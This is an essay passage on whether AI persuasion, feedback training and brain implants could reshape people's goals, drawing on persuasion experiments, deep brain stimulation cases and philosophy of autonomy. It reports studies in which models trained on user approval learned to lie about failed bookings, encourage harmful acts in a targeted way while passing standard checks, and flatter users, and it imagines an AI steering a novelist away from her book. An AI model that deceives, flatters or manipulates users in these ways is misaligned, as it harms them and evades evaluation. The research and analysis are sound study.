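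### What is left months later

Most of this influence fades within a month. In the 2025 experiments in the UK, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after that time. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in American voters' preferences lasted as long, but they based this figure on a correlation between each person's immediate change and their later one. When they directly compared the people who had talked to the two AIs, the remaining difference in preference was about a quarter of the original, and too small to distinguish from chance. The pro-Harris group was still 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her, but they found no corresponding difference for Trump.

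Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered again about politics, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The people who had heard the appeal for Save the Children made a new decision about donating after about four and a half months, and neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on that decision.

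A single conversation with an AI will therefore probably leave most people's opinions mostly unchanged. But the novelist's AI would have thousands of conversations with her, and these experiments didn't test what happens when an AI makes the same case every day for a year. The effects might build up, or she might get tired of hearing it. Choices can also outlast the attitudes that led to them. If the AI talked her into withdrawing the book from a publisher in March, she could regain all her enthusiasm by August and still have no publisher.

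### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People may be less guarded when an AI is helping them write than when it is arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and shifted the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

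*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen. When an opinionated assistant proposed text as they wrote, people spent less effort searching their memories for ideas and more judging and developing the assistant's ideas. An AI that drafted the novelist's goals would put her in the same position. She could reject any goal she disliked, but because she would be reacting to the AI's list, she might never think of a goal she would have come up with on her own.

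Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes, as most of the persuasion experiments did, and an opinion about social media is very different from a life's ambition. But the result still gives some reason to doubt that a person's approval of a draft shows what she wanted before she read it.

### Influence that nobody intended

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which way the AI would push people. An AI can also learn to influence people without anyone choosing this, as Russell argued about social media. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so that the kinds of answer users like become more common. Some of those answers are useful, but others get a thumbs-up because they flatter the user, hide a mistake, or leave the user wanting something easier to provide. The rating is the same in every case, so training strengthens all of these habits.

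Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more with whatever its users believe. RLHF learns a reward from people's comparisons of answers, then trains the model to score well on it. Training initially pushes the model towards agreement if, among the answers it already gives, those that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than those that don't. A modest bias among the people comparing answers can create that gap. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

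*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for user approval would lead it to manipulate or deceive users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In four settings, the model talked to users simulated by language models, which rated its answers. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

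| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish that the user already had | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user trying the harmful thing and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
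| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking result is a small version of what could happen to the novelist. The model couldn't give users the tickets they wanted, and one way it kept them satisfied was to make them want the tickets less. For example, it asked one user whether they were sure about New York in that weather.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed the mix of users so that only 2 per cent would reward harmful encouragement. The model, which could see a description of each user's character, learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, because they contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour.

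The researchers' attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model then discouraged users in subtler ways instead of lying to them. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but an AI that justified itself this way would sound very much like one serving its person's corrected wants.

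The study shows which behaviours training can produce if some users reward them, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for the simulated ratings, and they admit that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. Their training also looked only one or two exchanges ahead. When they tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. So they didn't demonstrate a model slowly changing what people want, which the mathematics of changing goals allows. The model influenced simulated beliefs and choices rather than anyone's lasting goals.

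A later paper, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), reproduced the targeting in a similar experiment, then compared it with training in which users' wish for validation was hidden from the model. The paper describes the hidden case as the usual one in training for empathy. In theory, a model trained this way learns to suit an average of all its users, and the title suggests that it becomes more willing to endorse what anyone has done. A merged AI, by contrast, would presumably notice what kind of person it was connected to.

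### Value judgements in real conversations

Field data can show whether anything like this happens outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to read and rate the conversations so that they wouldn't have to read private messages themselves.

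They call a value judgement distorted if it is not true to the person's own values, meaning the principles that guide them across many situations rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks with an AI about a plan to clear it, and comes under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should come first. Such a distortion is closer to a change in lasting goals than anything the persuasion experiments measured.

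But a transcript doesn't show what a person's values were beforehand. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated the potential for distortion, which depends on how far the user hands moral judgements over to the AI. If Claude helps someone work out her own values, the rating is "none". It is "moderate" if she regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person, and "severe" if she systematically relies on the AI for moral judgement, for instance by saying she trusts no other ethical guidance.

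Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and its chart shows moderate cases at about 1 in 210 and mild ones at 1 in 70. At a hundred million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues' illustrative number, there would be nearly 48,000 severe cases daily. All these figures are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is not a very strict test on a four-level scale.

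About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, the highest rate of any topic. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude sometimes confidently called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, and few users objected.

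People can ask an AI for a verdict without having their values changed by it. A woman who asks whether she was unfair to her sister might hear exactly what she would have concluded by herself. When the researchers looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as expressions of regret, they found none for value judgements in the main sample. They did find signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

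The method could easily miss people whose values have changed, because it counts only those who recognise the problem and say so in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues compare people who don't notice the change to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted. This lower approval offers only limited reassurance, because regret was one of the signs the researchers searched for, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well.

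These ratings are the kind of signal that Williams and colleagues warned about. A company that trained directly on them would be rewarding its chatbot for taking over people's moral judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training signal had the same fault, using a model that scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made this behaviour neither much more nor much less common. So the scores didn't reflect the users' apparent preference for handing over their judgement, but they did little to discourage Claude from taking it over.

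The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Anthropic says that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models, but that reducing it won't be enough to solve the problem, because users often hand over their judgement without any pressure from Claude.

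### People who resist, and changes they keep

Many people don't go along with the AI. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, so a small majority did not. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who decided that ChatGPT was flattering them. Some stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Many of the users suspected that the company had made it flattering to keep people coming back.

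People can resist in this way only if they notice the influence and have an alternative to the AI. Noticing may be difficult even now. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense of whether their AI partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A merger would also make it much harder to turn to an alternative, because someone with an AI joined to her brain couldn't so easily limit it to tasks such as spreadsheets.

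Some of the changes AI produces may be welcome. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and researchers followed up with them for two months. Someone who gave up such a belief after seeing better evidence might well be glad of the conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

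Asking people months later whether they are still content with a change may not reliably separate good influence from bad. In the Claude data, people who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and had apparently acted on them, mostly kept believing them, and they rated those conversations more favourably than average.

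## Whether brain implants can change what people want

A conversation can change what someone wants only through what she sees and hears, so she has some chance to notice and argue back. Merging with an AI would add a physical link to the brain. Companies testing brain-computer interfaces today mostly aim to read what people are trying to do with their bodies, and they aren't trying to change what people want. But doctors using deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver current to structures deep in the brain, have already altered patients' moods and cravings and, in one case, accidentally changed a patient's taste in music.

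### What today's interfaces read and write

Like Arbaugh's, Neuralink's later implants read intended movements from the motor cortex. The company had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that by November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement.

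Neuralink and its rivals are also decoding speech. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first person to receive its implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to talk to her grandchildren on a phone call, choosing her own words.

BCI Intel, an online tracker whose figures are approximate, counted about 100 people with interfaces in or on the cortex in March 2026, compared with more than 200,000 with deep brain stimulators. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) warns that the groups studied are small and sometimes overlap, and that nobody should yet treat any design as generally safe.

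Neuralink's work on writing to the brain is at an earlier stage. Neurotech Reports describes a Neuralink chip designed to stimulate the visual cortex through 1,680 channels, but the company's *Clinical Trials* page lists the trial for restoring vision as upcoming. In November 2026 the company received a patent on an interface made of living neurons, which would sit on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that a camera or electrodes would read those neurons and light would write to them.

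CorTec already has a simple two-way link between brain and computer. One of its patients received an implant that stimulated his cortex to help him recover movement after a stroke, and he later used the same implant to control a computer by thought. CorTec's chief executive told Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, that as far as the company knew, nobody had documented this combination before.

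### From a movement to a goal

All of these projects deal with movement, speech or sight. Reading a goal would be much harder, because decoding a movement only detects behaviour slightly early, and the same behaviour can serve opposite goals. Suppose the novelist used an implant to move a cursor to the "delete" button. Activity in her motor cortex would show where she wanted the cursor to go, but not whether she hated the chapter, wanted a shorter book or had given up on the novel.

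Training a decoder for goals would also be difficult. To train one for movement, engineers can ask someone to try to move her hand to the right, record what her neurons do, and label that pattern "right". But asking her to want to finish a novel wouldn't ensure that she did. Engineers would have to rely on what she says about her goals, and she may be mistaken or undecided about them.

In *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that Neuralink helps people but rejects Musk's larger aims. He points out that researchers have let people control computer games with their minds for more than 20 years, and he considers this much the same as controlling them by hand. He also argues that people can take in and give out only about 10 bits per second, roughly the speed of talking, whatever the medium. Musk hoped for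 a megabit per second, which is 100,000 times that rate. If Hoel is right, the limit is in the brain, and a faster implant won't remove it.

Hoel's limit is a serious problem for a merger that depends on exchanging ideas. It does much less to stop a device from influencing motivation, because a drive needn't carry much information. To interrupt a craving, a device has to recognise one state of the brain and respond to it.

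### Craving

Evidence that electrical stimulation of the brain can act as a reward goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed the lever again and again, although it brought them neither food nor water. They may not have enjoyed the stimulation, since an animal can be driven to repeat something without liking it much.

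In some newer treatments, a device controls when the current is delivered, instead of the patient triggering it as the rats did. Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022), in *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, tested such a device on two women, aged 45 and 56, with severe obesity and binge eating disorder. Both had regained most or all of the weight they lost after gastric bypass surgery. The researchers placed electrodes in the left and right nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure involved in reward, and recorded from them for six months before switching on the stimulation.

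The researchers first needed a sign that a binge was coming. In the laboratory, they lowered the women's mood and then offered them a buffet of their favourite foods. Slow electrical activity in the left accumbens rose in the two seconds before a bite at the buffet, but not at standard meals. At home, the women swiped a magnet to mark their cravings. The slow activity was stronger during cravings than during ordinary hunger, though in the second woman this was true only on the left side. So the signal had more to do with craving than with a need for food.

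The researchers then programmed the device to stimulate the accumbens whenever it detected this activity. After six months, the first woman reported 80 per cent fewer episodes of uncontrolled eating and the second 87 per cent fewer. They had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms without a prescribed diet or exercise programme, and the second no longer met the criteria for the disorder. Another report from 2022, *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity*, describes a participant who felt more in control of her eating within 24 hours of starting similar stimulation. Her weekly episodes fell from 12 to five over 12 weeks.

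These results come from very few people, with no separate control group. The detector was also imprecise. When it went off during the second woman's ordinary waking hours, the slow activity had risen in only 22 of 48 cases. The same activity occurs in sleep, so the researchers switched the stimulation off at night.

Shivacharan and colleagues think the device restored the women's self-control, and both women said they felt more in charge of what they ate. If the researchers are right, the device helped the women act on a goal they already had. But a weaker craving would also explain the results. For the novelist, a similar device might reduce the urge to watch videos in the evening, and she might be very grateful. If her urge to write had its own signal, the same method could reduce that too.

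A craving can also return. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (2026) reviews later recordings from three people in a trial of this kind of stimulation. One was taking tirzepatide, a drug that reduces appetite. In months two to four, her brain no longer showed the signal that accompanied the other two participants' episodes of preoccupation with food, and she had fewer of these episodes. In months five to seven, the signal and the episodes came back, although she was taking the maximum dose.

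### Mood

Treating depression means changing a state that affects almost everything a person wants. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood and whom neither drugs nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped. For ten days, the researchers recorded her brain activity through ten temporary electrodes and compared the recordings with her own ratings of her mood. Fast activity in her amygdala was a good indicator that her depression was worse. Stimulating part of the ventral striatum, in the reward pathway, made her feel better.

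She then received a permanent implant with one lead at each site. Whenever it detected the fast activity in the amygdala, it stimulated the other site for six seconds. It detected the activity 468 times on an average day, but the researchers limited it to 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of current, so that evening treatment wouldn't disturb her sleep.

Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days. Several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. Her own rating of her depression fell from 77 to 23 by the morning after treatment began. Under ordinary treatment, only about 3.5 per cent of people with depression this resistant recover within a year.

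She knew about the implant and had agreed to it, but at the setting the researchers chose, she couldn't feel the current or tell when it was acting. When they doubled the current or moved it to different contacts, she could feel it, and it sometimes worked less well. An AI with this kind of access to the novelist wouldn't need to persuade her with an argument she could reject. Hoel's 10 bits per second wouldn't limit the AI either, because the stimulation doesn't pass through her conscious attention.

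Scangos and colleagues caution that their study of one patient wasn't meant to establish whether the treatment works in general. The patient didn't know where or how strongly they were stimulating her brain, but the clinicians sometimes did, which could have affected the results.

Larger trials of stimulation for depression have had mixed results. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) describes two trials. In one, 10 of 25 patients improved significantly. In the other, more than 80 per cent responded after six months, though all of them knew they were receiving the treatment. Researchers then ended two large trials early because patients receiving stimulation were doing no better than the control groups. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg are more hopeful in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (2025). They cite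 an analysis of 275 patients in which half responded over the long term, and note that two more trials are under way, TRANSCEND in the United States and FORESEE III in Europe. No regulator had approved the treatment when they wrote.

Most of that evidence concerns constant stimulation, and there is less evidence for devices that respond to a brain signal. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) found only five psychiatric studies of such devices, each with one to five participants. A trial of a treatment with the same design as the one Scangos and colleagues tested now includes a blinded stage that compares responsive stimulation with stimulation on a fixed schedule, according to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025). In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced that its responsive implant had put five of six patients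 into remission. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the team had no control group and had published no paper, and that its leader founded the company that plans to sell the device.

These trials measure symptoms, so they don't show how much a patient's goals changed. Someone who recovers from depression may start seeing her friends again, but this could be because she now wants to or because she always wanted to and now has the energy.

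### Johnny Cash

The clearest case of a new preference came from a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a Dutch patient who had had the disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. Within six months, his score on a standard severity scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

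Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best, followed by the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. But whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites.

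The current apparently changed how rewarding some music could be. It contained no information about Johnny Cash, and nobody had intended it to affect the patient's taste for country music. Chance determined which song the patient heard, much as experience determines the details of what the cortex learns when drives train it.

The new taste also lasted as long as the device had power, much longer than the effects of talking to a chatbot, most of which faded within months. People would therefore depend on whoever maintained the device. Hoel notes that hundreds of blind people have useless or failing eye implants because the companies that made them went out of business. A person whose enthusiasms relied on an implant might lose them in the same way.

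This is only one patient, and his doctors observed the reversals when the power happened to fail rather than in a controlled experiment. A preference for one singer is also much less significant than a life's ambition, though it was more than a passing mood, since he played the singer's records for years.

### Whether the patient becomes someone else

Clinicians and ethicists disagree about whether deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities or whether most of the apparent change comes from relief from a long illness. Mr. B.'s case fits either view. He became confident, calm and assertive, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version of himself.

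Mantione and colleagues suggest that the current may have changed his taste by acting on the reward system or its connections with the cortex. They also suggest that his new confidence may have changed it. When he played Cash's songs, he walked up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film, and the music may have suited him better now that he was more confident. They reject the idea that Cash was a new obsession, because the patient listened for pleasure and felt no distress if someone stopped him. The reversals don't show which explanation is right, since he presumably also lost some of his confidence when the power went off.

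One case isn't enough to tell whether the change came from relief from illness or from the current acting directly on reward. If relief explains it, an AI might have little power to redirect a healthy person by the same means, but a healthy person would have less protection if the current acted on reward directly.

The patients in these studies were mostly pleased. Mr. B. thought he had improved, both women in the eating trial welcomed their greater control, and the woman with depression preferred the site where the current felt pleasurable and energising. But they had all volunteered for brain surgery to escape symptoms they hated, so their approval is weak evidence about how people would judge changes they hadn't asked for. Mr. B. was also happy with a change he hadn't asked for, his love of Johnny Cash, but he was judging the music while the stimulation was making him love it, and he would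 probably have approved of any singer it had made him love.

### The link in the other direction

Urban presented this sort of influence as a benefit in his 2017 Wait But Why article on Neuralink. He explained that a whole-brain interface would need to stimulate any part of the brain, because people would use it to receive sights, sounds and thoughts as well as send them. This would also let them control their own appetites. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf imagined enjoying the experience of chocolate cake without eating any. The writer Ramez Naam imagined telling the device to make him hungry for lunch around noon and to reduce his sugar cravings.

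Urban justifies this on the grounds that the limbic system often makes people want things that are bad for them. For example, it makes them eat a ninth sweet in a row, against the prefrontal cortex's judgement, because it evolved when the next meal might be days away. This argument fits badly with the limbic-system analogy, because it treats some of the limbic system's wants as mistakes that the cortex could correct with better equipment. An AI in the cortex's place might use the same reasoning to turn down any human wants it considered outdated.

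The treatment for depression already has the basic parts of such an arrangement. The implant detects a sign that something is wrong and applies current until the sign goes away. In that case the patient wanted to get better, and her doctors chose the signal, the threshold and the daily limit. If an AI could adjust those settings itself, it might stop the novelist from minding that chapter nineteen was bad instead of helping her improve it.

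No existing implant could install a particular ambition. Scangos and colleagues needed ten electrodes and ten days to find one good combination of sites in one woman, and other patients may need different sites. But an AI could encourage a behavior by stimulating a rewarding site whenever the novelist did it, as the lever did for the rats. She might then learn the ambition without the AI having to write it into her brain. No one knows whether this could redirect something as complicated as a career. The AI could also give her reasons for the new ambition in conversation, which would make it feel less strange to her.

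### A link that only reads

Engineers could avoid much of this danger by building implants that read brain activity but can't stimulate the brain. Neuralink's current users already control computers this way. The novelist would send her wishes through an implant, and the AI would answer on a screen or through headphones. It could still try to persuade her, but it couldn't stimulate her nucleus accumbens.

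An implant that only reads brain signals would preserve the claim that humans supply the AI's wants, since signals would still travel from the person to the machine. The user could also still learn things through her own senses, without the implant. Such an implant would most weaken the claim that the AI is part of her. Musk wanted the AI to feel like "you", and an answer on a screen is harder to mistake for one's own thought. Sutskever's version would be weaker too, because it needs a link that writes to the brain.

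How much speed a merger would lose by not writing to the brain depends on whether Hoel is right that people can take in only about 10 bits per second by any route. If so, writing to the brain would hardly improve on a screen, and a merger would lose little without it, but it would also gain little from a faster connection. If Hoel is wrong, a link that writes could be very useful, and people who refused one might fall behind those who accepted it.

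A compromise would be to stimulate only the areas that handle the senses. An electrode in the visual cortex can't deliver current directly to the nucleus accumbens, and an AI can't change that by altering the implant's software. The protection is incomplete, because stimulating one region affects others connected to it. It would also disappear with the whole-brain interface that Urban describes, which could stimulate any region.

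Even an implant that only reads brain activity could help an AI change what people want. If it showed the AI the novelist's cravings and pleasures as they happened, the AI could detect within seconds which words or pictures affected her, without waiting for her to click or rate anything. It could then adjust what she saw next on her screen, which could have some of the effect of stimulating her brain directly.

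## When a goal that has been shaped is still one's own

The novelist's ambition came partly from influences she didn't choose. Her mother read to her every night, a teacher praised a story she wrote at eleven, and she was probably born with a temperament that suits working alone. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that no person is self-made. If outside influence were enough to make a goal someone else's, then even without AI nobody would have goals of their own.

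People also shape each other's wants on purpose, sometimes for good reasons. Kanwal and Tran give the example of public health programmes that try to make people want cigarettes less. So a critic who thinks AI influence would make the human role of setting goals meaningless needs a test that the bedtime stories pass and the AI's influence fails.

Suppose that over eighteen months the AI steers the novelist away from her book and toward the video feed, without ever lying to her. When a chapter goes badly, it offers her something funny to watch. It occasionally mentions how few first novels sell, and it responds warmly when she takes an evening off. By the end she has put the manuscript in a drawer, watches for three hours a night, and is content. If a friend asks whether she misses writing, she truthfully says no.

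### Whether she endorses the new want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave one of the best-known answers in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have desires, such as wanting a drug, but they also have what Frankfurt called second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Pomona College's notes on the paper describe his unwilling addict, who craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he takes it, he can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him. A "wanton" has conflicting desires and doesn't mind which of them he acts on. In his later Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described the underlying ability as detaching oneself from what is going on in one's mind and then approving or disapproving of it. Korsgaard also relies on reflection, but she asks whether a desire is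 a reason to act, while Frankfurt asks only whether the person wants it to move her.

By this standard the novelist's new want is her own, because she wants to watch the feed and is happy to want that. She would have failed the test in the fourth month, when she watched most evenings and despised herself for it. She passed later because the AI carried on until she stopped minding. It is awkward for Frankfurt that a want can go from failing his test to passing it because the manipulation was completed.

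Frankfurt does have a category that may fit the novelist, the willing addict, who is glad to be addicted. As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt thought this man acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. Frankfurt could say the same of the novelist if she would watch the feed whatever she thought of it, but not if she could easily stop and just didn't want to.

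The usual objection is that someone can engineer the endorsement along with the desire. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 what was so special about second-order volitions, since a person might be a wanton about those too, indifferent to which of them prevails. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's complaint that it is arbitrary to stop at that level by appealing to a "decisive commitment", and reports that Frankfurt later admitted this notion was terribly obscure. Frankfurt came to rely instead on wholeheartedness, which requires that the person have no reservations about the desire and that it fit reasonably well with the rest of her mind.

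A test of coherence would catch clumsy manipulation. If the novelist still buys notebooks and can't bear to read her friends' reviews, the AI has left some of her old desires in place. But a capable AI would change those too. Christman points out that conditioning can produce a coherent set of desires, and that someone could manipulate an entire life coherently.

Frankfurt was willing to accept this, at least for moral responsibility. In a passage that his critic Mele quotes in *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Frankfurt says of someone who is wholeheartedly behind a desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way". His view has some merit, since nobody chooses where her first desires come from, and people do seem to make accidental ones their own by standing behind them, as Mr. B. did with Johnny Cash. But his view also makes Musk's sixth premise, that the wants would remain people's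 own, very easy to satisfy, because an AI could do so by shaping people so thoroughly that they stood wholeheartedly behind the wants it gave them.

### Whether she would accept how it came about

Christman thinks that the history of a desire matters. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which in simpler words say that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

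1. she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended;
2. her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose the novelist sees a log of the eighteen months and learns that the funny videos arrived within a minute of each failed paragraph, and that the AI mentioned sales figures mainly when she was tired. If she would have stopped this had she noticed it, her want isn't autonomous, however content she is. Her love of books is autonomous by the same test, because she wouldn't have resisted the bedtime stories even if she had known that her mother hoped to make her a reader.

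The critics need this result, and it doesn't depend on judging novels to be better than videos. Christman deliberately avoids such rankings. He argues that if autonomy depended on having objectively good reasons for a desire, it would be disconnected from the judgements of real people. He also says that someone could autonomously want her choices to be formed by a process that others would regard as subverting her autonomy, and still be governing herself. If the novelist had asked the AI in January to help her lose interest in a book that was making her miserable, the same eighteen months might be unobjectionable.

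But the AI can also shape her judgement of the log. Christman himself raises this problem against a similar view, that a desire is someone's own if she still identifies with it after learning where it came from. He objects that the conditioning might be strong enough to survive the discovery. His own extra conditions should exclude a person whose capacity to reflect has been damaged, but the novelist's hasn't. She can think about the feed calmly and logically for as long as she likes, but the AI has changed the values she judges it by. She now regards her old ambition as vanity, and she reads the log as a recovered patient might read a good therapist's notes.

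Christman could ask what the novelist would have said before her values changed. In January she would have resisted the life she leads now. But the AI never had to persuade her to accept it then. It only had to make each change small enough for her to accept at the time, and she might have accepted them all. Christman later developed his view around the idea of "non-alienation", which Quante (2012) assesses in *Autonomous by default*. This idea doesn't obviously help here, because the novelist doesn't feel alienated from her evenings.

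### Whether the want shrank to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable. He calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what a person can get without her intending or noticing it. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy. One way to detect an adaptive preference is to restore the missing option. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as someone lowers the branch, his dislike of them was adaptive.

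The novelist could have opened the manuscript on any evening, but the AI made something else more attractive. On Elster's account, there is little wrong with that. There would be more wrong if the AI had also made writing harder, for instance by returning each draft with a longer list of faults. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when it discouraged people from taking trips it couldn't book.

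Elster's worry could matter more to a merger than this example suggests, because a person's options can shrink without anyone steering her. If the AI can write a better novel in an afternoon than she can in six years, she may decide that she never much wanted to write. The AI would then be serving what she really wants, but she would want it because the AI had left her little else that seemed worth doing. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care and obedience at face value when people form them under unequal power, and power between a person and a superintelligence would be about as unequal as it can get.

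Still, some adjustments are sensible. A woman of fifty who has stopped wanting to be a ballerina is probably happier for it, and nobody can offer her a place in a ballet company to test whether she would still want one.

### From the button to the upbringing

Philosophers who write about free will have examined much more extreme cases of manipulation. Many are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for what they do even if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Derk Pereboom challenges this view with his four-case argument. De Marco and Cyr describe the cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In all four, a Professor Plum kills a man named White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, such as responding to reasons and approving of his own desires.

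1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough that he decides to kill.
2. Manipulators programme Plum in advance to behave in this way.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish society that instils the same tendencies in him.
4. Nobody manipulates Plum. He comes to have the same tendencies in an ordinary world where earlier causes determine everything.

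Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in only one of them. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary world either, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

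A similar series of cases starts with an implant that makes the feed rewarding, moves to a childhood in a house where the television was always on, and ends with a novelist who tires of her book without anyone's influence. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, her desire for the feed is no less her own than her ambition was. But Pereboom's conclusion is about responsibility, and someone who deserves neither praise nor blame for her goals can still lose them. The conclusion therefore doesn't support a reply that Musk's defenders might make, that an AI can't take away something people never had. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that people's reactions to manipulation cases are really about the victim's autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require.

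Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He starts with the ordinary Plum, says that an open-minded person should be undecided about him, and concludes that they should also be undecided about the Plum with the button. Defenders of this approach also mention new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled. A woman who is glad that she stopped writing after her first child was born would not think of herself as a victim.

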